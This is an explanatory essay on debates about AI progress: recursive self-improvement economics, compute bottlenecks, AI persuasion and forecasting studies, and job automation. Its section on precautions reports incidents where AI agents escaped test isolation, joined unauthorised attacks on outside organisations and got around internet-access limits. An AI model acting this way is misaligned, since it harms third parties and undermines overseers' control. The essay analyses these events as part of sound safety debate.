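As Narayanan says, "recursive self-improvement" has no fixed meaning. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even when the gains quickly fizzle out, while Anthropic reserves it for AI that designs its own successor with no human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors therefore ask the narrower question of whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

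Their condition extends the growth law behind the forecasts of an intelligence explosion. In that law, progress accelerates if r, the return to research, is greater than 1, provided that research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software. While people still do much of the work, better software adds less than that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

r × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

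Each quantity is a ratio of percentage changes. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a company needs a third of the computing power to train an equally good model. If research effort has to triple each year to achieve this, the first quantity, r, is 1.

Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. For an AI company to keep up the pace without new staff or chips, those seven points would have to make AI useful enough to triple the company's research effort, which works out to roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the feedback would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

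Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised researchers' productivity by at most 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9%. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per point. The feedback would then be roughly four to seven times too weak, close to Naam's estimate.

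But these are averages over more than a year, and later points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added more than 15%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A note about the paper published by METR (2026) includes the view of two of its authors that the evidence for any particular obstacle is not overwhelming.

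The value of r is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put the yearly gain at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold gain for the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Estimates for all of training are 3.5-fold and tenfold. The next table applies each estimate to the economists' condition, keeping their assumption that research effort triples every year.

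| Yearly gain in algorithms | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the economists' upper figure of 9% would be enough, and their conclusion would reverse. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. In July OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that added compute counts as research effort, the company is using more effort for each improvement than the calculation assumes, and r is lower.

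The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but one could still happen if AI adds research effort quickly enough to compensate. The growth law already assumes that ideas get harder to find.

METR later found that the pace rose at Anthropic while the company was also adding chips and using far more AI. Nobody has observed what would happen if those increases stopped, so this finding doesn't settle the question either.

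### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

A shortage of computing power is the most concrete reason to expect the feedback to weaken. Suppose a company has enough chips for a hundred large experiments a week. If AI gives it the equivalent of ten times as many researchers, they can propose ten times as many experiments, but the company can still run only a hundred. Experiments already used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The final training of models for release used the other 10%.

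More researchers would still help if they chose better experiments, found mistakes before a run began or learned as much from smaller models. How much they would help depends on how far research labour can replace chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from how AI companies adjusted their mix of researchers and chips as chip prices changed relative to wages. If a company buys many more chips and hires fewer people when chips get cheaper, it can probably replace one with the other easily.

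Their answer depends on whether they assume that experiments must grow along with a company's best model. If a useful experiment needs the same computing power however large that model is, labour appears to be a good substitute for chips. If experiments have to grow with the model, labour is hardly a substitute at all. Each assumption is probably right for some kinds of research. Engineers can use a few chips to test a faster way to run a model, but the benefits of some training methods appear only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

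They suggest a direct test in which a company would give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their results. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates differ between small and large models, which suggests another way chips might limit progress. If the best new algorithms work well only in very large models, a company with a fixed number of chips will eventually be unable to benefit from better algorithms. But perhaps researchers found such algorithms because their companies were expanding rapidly and wanted methods suited to large models. A company short of chips might look for and find different algorithms. Past data can't easily distinguish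 these explanations.

The feedback could also produce a short spurt of progress and then weaken. Suppose training a model has two parts, each using half the chips, and AI can improve only one. If it makes that part ten times as efficient, training needs 55% as many chips as before, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Even if that part needed no chips at all, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until someone improved the other part.

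The most recent evidence supports the forecasters. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also removed the supporting analysis from the published version, so other researchers can't tell whether METR has overlooked something.

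### Signs that the loop is closing

The clearest sign that AI is speeding up its own development would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while its spending on staff and chips stayed the same. This is unlikely to happen on its own, because leading companies are adding staff and chips as fast as they can. Outsiders could still compare progress with spending if companies published the right figures. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving, how companies divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

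Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. If perplexity improved ever faster without a matching increase in computing power, the gain would be hard to dismiss as better preparation for benchmarks.

If AI is increasingly driving its own development, the effects should also appear in everyday research. Each new model would raise its developer's research output by more than the last one did, people would intervene less often in tasks that take days, and experts who repeated the test by Kirgis and colleagues would start to accept the results. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching the price of computing power as well. If algorithms improve much faster than factories can supply chips, each chip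 can do more valuable work and companies will pay more to rent it. Ordinary growth in demand would also raise the price, so a rising price is only supporting evidence.

If AI were not making its own development ever faster, Anthropic's pace might settle at around twice its old level, or fall back once AI had found the easy improvements. Benchmark scores would keep rising in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but AI's ability to complete long, real research tasks would fall further behind. Each further point on the ECI would take more chips and staff than the last. Even then, a company that stayed at double speed would make eight years' worth of its earlier progress in four, so the forecast dates could move earlier without an intelligence explosion.

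A slowdown in AI progress in 2027 might be hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If the companies follow through, progress could level off because they chose to slow down, and that would be weak evidence of how fast AI could have improved itself.

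## Does more capable AI gain more power over people and events?

Even if AI companies automate their own research, the systems they build would still have to affect the world outside those companies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. For example, a program may be able to design a perfect bridge, but only someone who can buy the steel and close the road has the power to build it.

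Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence in two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, and then people lose control of them. The forecasters doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they want AI trained to act in people's interests however powerful it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. That is much easier if AI can't outwit or persuade the people in charge of it, so their approach depends heavily on how far AI can surpass people in these abilities.

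### How much room there is above people

Narayanan and Kapoor think chance sets a low limit on how well anyone can do many important tasks. They call the mistakes that no skill can prevent "irreducible error". If trained people with good tools are already near that limit in politics or business, a more capable AI would gain little there.

The AI Futures Project sees little reason to think that humans are at the limit of either persuasion or forecasting. Someone who had only met people from her own village could not have predicted how charismatic Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs would be. Evolution put no particular pressure on our ancestors to forecast as well as possible, so people are unlikely to be exactly at the limit, though they could still be close to it.

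A small advantage can also be enough if a system can use it many times. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each contest, such as a lawsuit or a bid for a contract. It has about an 82% chance of winning most of a hundred contests, and is almost certain to win most of a thousand. This assumes that the contests are independent and that the losing side never adapts, though real opponents do adapt. But an AI system could enter far more contests than a person, because a company can run many copies of it at once. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the hypothetical example of a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed.

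Dwarkesh Patel objects that the most powerful people in the world are not the cleverest. The essay answers that powerful people hire clever ones, and that an AI system could hire both people and other AI systems. It concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. This position is reasonable and doesn't require the near-omnipotence that Lee finds implausible. It is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy, since an AI system would need money and access to people to hire them, and people can try to withhold both.

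### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it won't outperform teams of people, and more so if the teams have simple automated tools. The second is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that the wording needed some care because they hadn't decided how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

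### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four persuasion experiments with almost 19,000 conversations and nearly 7,000 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average change in opinion relative to that of people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

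| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics and researched them for about 8 hours | 8.3 points |
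| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade by providing information | About 13 points |

All the groups except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI models' average.

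AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

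Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people's slowness is irrelevant in most areas. Here that slowness seems to explain AI's whole advantage, even though they chose this area as an example of one with little room to outperform people. They could answer that AI argued no better than a well-prepared person when it had the same time and word limit, which suggests that people are already close to the best anyone can do in fifty words. But a campaign using AI to win votes has no reason to slow it to human speed.

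In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier test in which AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so giving money away isn't necessarily against their self-interest. The test was therefore weak evidence of whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. The objection is stronger when only £1 is at stake. Someone who is still glad the next day that she gave has acted on her own values. In a proper test, AI would have to try to persuade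 people to do something they would clearly regret, such as giving a stranger their bank password, and that would be hard to do ethically.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* says events are already proving the prediction wrong, and cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots, including that of a fourteen-year-old. These terrible cases do involve people acting against their own interests, but it is hard to establish how much the chatbot contributed to each death. The cases also include no comparison with trained humans, and cult leaders and con artists have persuaded people to ruin or kill themselves too.

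The effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Many people talk to chatbots every day, though, and the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow. They tested only written conversations between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker in the same room might do better against AI.

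Nobody has yet tested the prediction about self-interest. The broader claim behind it, that AI could not be much more persuasive than trained people, has failed for written conversation, at least when researchers measure the effect immediately afterward.

### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a website where people compete to predict events. Hundreds of entrants forecast questions such as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building it.

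The cup covers only four months, and the humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such victories as more like exhibition results than the results of a strict contest. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but now thinks it is close. He believes AI still has worse judgement than people but needs it less, because it can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Much of AI's advantage seems to come from volume, as in the persuasion experiments.

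Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, are a harder comparison. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute said the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than surpassing them. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

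Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has even matched superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections bear directly on what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. And some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, had nothing to do with geopolitics.

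Metaculus ran four quarterly forecasting contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that the professionals won all four, though one lead was small enough to be due to chance. The last contest covered the second quarter of 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that the results are weak evidence about who would win now.

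Some evidence also supports the idea of a low ceiling. For many questions, ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results of 527 forecasters in August and found that none had reliably beaten the price they were shown. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. We would expect this result if market prices already contain nearly everything that anyone can know, but also if these two had mostly copied the price.

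Some developers say their systems can beat the market. One told Astral Codex Ten, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That would mean capability had turned directly into power, although the developer got the money and therefore the power. But the return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and with so many people betting, a few will do extremely well by luck. Hindustan Times reported that another company's AI has earned a more ordinary 6% since June on a starting sum of $100,000.

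The forecasting prediction, as worded, has held so far, because nobody has shown AI beating an up-to-date team of trained people on geopolitical questions. It may not hold for much longer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that AI equals or beats the best humans on standard questions, but reported that experts still thought it was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast well decades ahead. These gaps matter for power because anyone planning to influence events needs to predict the effects of their actions, often years ahead.

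Narayanan and Kapoor's allowance for "simple automated tools" could also make their prediction almost impossible to refute. Many human forecasters now use AI for research and second opinions. If a chatbot counts as a simple tool, AI would have to outperform people who are using AI themselves.

### Mathematics and software flaws

Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on chance, so mathematics has no irreducible error to limit how far AI can outperform human experts. On the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the collection between them to address errors in 42% of its problems, but the corrections couldn't account for most of the increase.

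AI has also produced new mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended theorem, but this is far less work than checking the whole proof. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

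In the summer of 2026, the best professional forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems before the end of the year. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among the forecasters' failures to anticipate AI progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, since they always said that AI would far surpass people at a few tasks. A theorem also gives its discoverer very little power until someone finds a use for it. But a person or an AI system that finds a serious flaw in a program may be able to take over the computers that run it. A claim to have found such a flaw is also easy to check by trying to exploit it on a test copy of the program.

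In September 2026 OpenAI classed its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Its 2025 safety framework reserved this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI made this judgement itself, and most outsiders can't test it because the public version of the model refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. But AI agents had already broken into several real organisations, which is strong evidence that the ability is real.

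Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders often gain more than attackers from such abilities, because they can search their own systems and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software. This works well for a company with good engineers, but a hospital running twenty-year-old software may take months to install a repair, for the same reasons Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. Slow adoption therefore makes their forecast about security less plausible, even though it supports their forecast about jobs.

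### Do ordinary precautions keep people in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be outside the AI model. A marketer and a thief can both ask a model for the same persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff to stop the thief. They think the same defences would help against an AI system that pursued aims of its own. They also expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has worked well on less important tasks. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

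The AI Futures Project expects such controls to fail against superhuman AI, and it explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everybody else. In the joke, a good password is enough against anyone except Mossad, which no defense can stop. Ordinary security rests on three assumptions: that defenders know which parts of their own system they can trust, that attackers will spend only limited effort on them, and that the police and courts will still be there after an attack. A hostile superintelligence might violate all three. Intelligence agencies can't rely on the first assumption, so they also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal, and the forecasters want AI companies to put the same effort into alignment.

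Several incidents in 2026 tested existing controls on much weaker systems. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. Nobody had authorised any of these agents to enter outside systems.

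These incidents can be read as routine engineering failures. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and proper isolation would have given the agents no way to reach a real company. Several of the agents had been asked to hack something and were doing that task against the wrong target. People could still stop them. OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models after the September incident, and Reuters reported that it then shelved a planned release because the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this response to a system that misbehaved.

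The other reading is that this was an early loss of control. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that no person had ordered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, a week after the attack ended. The September incident came after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The behaviour may also become more common as models improve. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had not been told to touch in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off some of Astra's safeguards, so these figures don't show how often the released version would do the same.

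The two readings are compatible, because a loss of control could well begin with a badly configured test. But the incidents expose a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It relies on customers and regulators demanding good behaviour before trusting a system with anything important, and these agents did their damage inside AI companies, before any customer had to trust them. The forecasters have always expected the danger to start there. However, the agents only gained brief access to some computers, which is much less than lasting power. To keep power, they would have needed machines that nobody could switch off, and money or human helpers to maintain them, at least until automation made the helpers unnecessary.

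## How fast will work be automated?

In *AI 2040*, most Americans have lost their jobs by the late 2030s even though governments have deliberately slowed AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform work, but they think this will take decades and that people will move into new jobs as it happens. Neither outcome is visible in today's statistics, so both predictions depend on arguments about how automating some tasks affects the rest of the economy.

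### Growth and jobs in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which AI companies still haven't automated coding in 2027. In 2028, AI disrupts several other professions about as much as it disrupts software engineering today. There are still plenty of well-paid software engineers, but they spend much of their time managing AI agents. Kokotajlo thinks the real world will probably move a bit faster than it does in the scenario.

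In one scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, as much as it would grow in 25 years at a more usual 2.5%. Governments worry that such speed is destabilising, so they limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots and letting firms trade permits for them. One reason for a limit, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that China would have good reason to feel threatened if America grew much faster. If the two economies started at the same size and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be nine times the size of China's after ten years.

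Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. The government pays citizens a dividend from the large revenue the permits raise. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035, after adjusting for an extreme fall in prices. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the 2035 figure at $1 million.

Both figures are hard to reconcile with the growth rate. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would take roughly 18 times what the American economy now produces in a year, but three years of growth at 85% a year would make the economy only about six times as large. Much of the dividend's apparent size probably comes from how the scenario values goods that have become very cheap. The dividend's size is therefore a poor guide to what share of the country's income people would receive.

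### An artificial workforce

Kokotajlo's case for such rapid growth starts with AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, the level at which Plan A pauses. He treats this AI as an extra population of workers who are cheaper and faster than people. This population can grow as fast as factories make chips and robots, which he thinks could mean doubling once or twice a year, while the human population grows by a couple of percent a year at most. At first the AI workers can do only desk jobs, but robots later let them do physical work too.

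Suppose people do 100 units of work a year, AI does one, and the amount AI does doubles twice a year.

| Year | Work done by people | Work done by AI | Growth in total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 3% |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 64 | 41% |
| 4 | 100 | 256 | 117% |

If buildings and machinery keep up, output grows about as fast as total work. AI grows at the same rate throughout, yet the economy goes from ordinary growth to more than doubling in a year. This is why the forecasters aren't troubled that AI has had little effect on growth so far. But the first two rows would look the same if AI were about to run out of tasks it could do.

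The scenario's numbers are much larger. Webull quotes the scenario as having 60 million AI agents in 2033, running continuously at 20 times human speed. A person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time, so these agents would do the work of five billion full-time workers, more than the number of people in the world who now have jobs.

Trammell and Korinek review economic theory on automation and find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do everything involved in production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. So an AI company could automate its own research, as the forecasters expect, and the economy could still grow at its usual pace until machines could also do most other work.

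In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could make economic growth about ten times as fast, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. One mechanism is that if machines could do workers' jobs, an economy could use extra output to expand its workforce as well as its equipment. Today it can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. Doubling both would roughly double output, and the larger workforce would also come up with more ideas that every firm could use. They also considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production.

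Trammell and Korinek say that wages could rise or fall. If output grows 20-fold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 6%, total wages double. If their share falls to 1%, total wages drop to a third of their original level. Owners of chips and robots would do extremely well in both cases, so most people's living standards would depend heavily on a dividend or on what they already owned.

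Kokotajlo's argument is about AI that matches the best experts at everything. *AI 2040* reaches that level in the mid-2030s but already has growth at 85% by 2032–33, so it depends on weaker AI being able to do most of the work, which is harder to defend.

### Robots and factories

Even with unlimited software, an economy would still need machines to do physical work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods by using its factories to build more factories. If plants ran as they do now, the economy would double every 1.1 years, growing 84% a year, which is almost exactly the figure in *AI 2040*. It would double in about ten months if plants ran around the clock, as in wartime, and in six months if no machine ever stopped.

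Those speeds are possible only once the economy has reorganised to produce mainly machinery, power plants and other things that help it grow, which are a small part of American production today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore also models the transition, using energy production as a proxy for the size of the economy. It assumes that people keep consuming as much as they do now and that everything else goes into expansion. In this model, energy production could double within roughly four years of full automation, though not within the first two, and then double again in about two more years.

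Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year. No large economy has sustained that for long, but it is far below 85%. The four years also begin only when machines can do everything. *AI 2040* could still be right if most of its early growth came from software, research and other services that need little new machinery. Growth of 85% would then mean vastly more digital work but not many more houses or cars.

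Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that this number was doubling every six months. At that rate, they would make over 260 million in 2032. If humanoid production instead doubled every ten months, as production of four-legged robots was doing, the 2032 figure would be about five million. Manufacturers made 570,000 robotic arms, an established technology, in 2025, and that number was doubling only every eight years.

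Epoch AI warns that the trend for humanoid robots starts from a tiny and unusual base. Its analysis also assumes that ordinary human managers, engineers and factory workers run the expansion, so it doesn't estimate how much AI could speed it up. The range from five million to 260 million is so wide that the current trend is of little use for predicting physical work in the 2030s.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to begin by directing human workers, making them more productive at physical tasks. Robots would later replace them in fully automatic factories. Forethought thinks this process would start after an intelligence explosion and go more slowly, though it might eventually become extremely fast. Even on the forecasters' view, then, people could have a great deal of work in the early years, but AI would be supervising them, the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor hope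 for.

### Weak links

The best-known economic argument for slower change comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), he tried to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. A factory needs electricity, transport, materials and skilled staff. If the power keeps failing, better staff and materials won't help much. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when everything else improves quickly.

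For a single job, the effect follows Amdahl's law, the rule that also limits how much AI could speed up AI research. Let s be the share of working time that AI can speed up, and k how many times faster it makes that part. Then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI does nine hours of the work 100 times faster. Those nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the remaining hour of work still takes an hour. The whole job now takes about 65 minutes, about nine times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take an hour, so it would be only ten times faster.

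Something similar can happen across a whole economy. If an industry that accounts for 2% of output became infinitely productive, and its products were poor substitutes for everything else, total output might rise by only about 2%. Farming, for example, shrank as a share of the economy after machines, fertilisers and better seeds made farmers much more productive. People can eat only so much, so spending moved to things that were harder to produce.

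The same formula also helps the forecasters.

| Share of the job that AI does 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation adds far more to productivity than going from nothing to 90%. Productivity could therefore rise modestly for years while AI takes over most of a job, then jump when it takes over the rest. As long as weak links exist, they are a good reason to expect small effects, but the formula doesn't predict how long they will last.

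### The last tenth of the work

Firms would have a strong reason to automate the remaining work. In the example, the hour that still needs a person makes up 92% of the time the job now takes. Before AI, it was 10%, so automating it would have saved little time.

Narayanan replies with cases in which automation created work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he writes that cash machines made it cheaper for American banks to open branches. The branches still needed tellers for whatever the machines couldn't do, so the number of tellers grew. He notes that AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet employment of translators has stayed roughly stable. Since the days of machine code, several waves of new tools have each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, and employment in software has grown roughly 10,000-fold.

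He calls the opposite view the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He is right that the amount isn't fixed. When translation gets cheaper, people want more of it, but this creates jobs for translators only if part of the work still requires a person. That was true in each of his examples.

The number of bank tellers in the United States later fell, because customers started banking online and on their phones and had less reason to visit a branch. Tellers lost some of the tasks that cash machines had left them. If AI reaches the level described in *AI 2040*, it could take over the routine work first and later the tasks that workers moved on to.

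Narayanan expects people to keep the job of judging AI's work. He compares the change to ships gaining engines. The people who row a boat also steer it, but on a modern ship engines do the physical work, and it may take dozens of specialists to choose the course and keep the ship on it. He sees the same shift in his own field, where testing AI agents has become a speciality separate from building them. Each new capability also needs testing in law, journalism and every other setting where people want to use it, so better AI creates more of this work.

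This is plausible for the next few years, but AI can also supervise AI. In Plan A, independently trained systems monitor one another. People would probably still want a human to decide what the systems are for, but that may take far fewer people than the work did before it was automated. Narayanan's argument would then depend on demand for the work growing a great deal.

Other tasks may remain human because they are physical. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes a nurse's job as a changing bundle of tasks. AI may take over recording a patient's vital signs and ordering supplies, and it can help write discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. Nurses also take on new tasks, such as monitoring patients at home, which nobody did 30 years ago. How long nurses keep bathing patients depends more on robots than on language models, and on whether patients would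 accept being bathed by a robot.

Kokotajlo agrees that a few jobs would survive because customers value the human touch, as with handmade goods. But output in *AI 2040* keeps nearly doubling each year, which is possible only if the rest of the economy could manage without the work of the 8% of Americans who still have jobs. If every other industry had to wait for that work, output could not keep growing that fast, because the number of people can't double each year. Someone who thinks people will always have to approve medicines, settle legal disputes or take responsibility for mistakes should therefore doubt the growth figures as well as the employment figure.

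### Who uses AI, and who pays for it

AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence that adoption is fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. The exact figures for 2026 are uncertain, but few companies this large have ever grown this fast.

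Kokotajlo uses revenue to estimate roughly when AI will be able to automate the whole economy. He reckons that companies that had automated it would earn something like $40 trillion a year. When they first built AI capable of this, they would earn much less, perhaps $1 trillion to $4 trillion a year, because they would still need to build enough computers and overcome delays in putting the AI to work. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled every year for a long time. If it were $70 billion a year in September 2026 and kept tripling annually, it would pass $1 trillion in early 2029 and $4 trillion in mid-2030.

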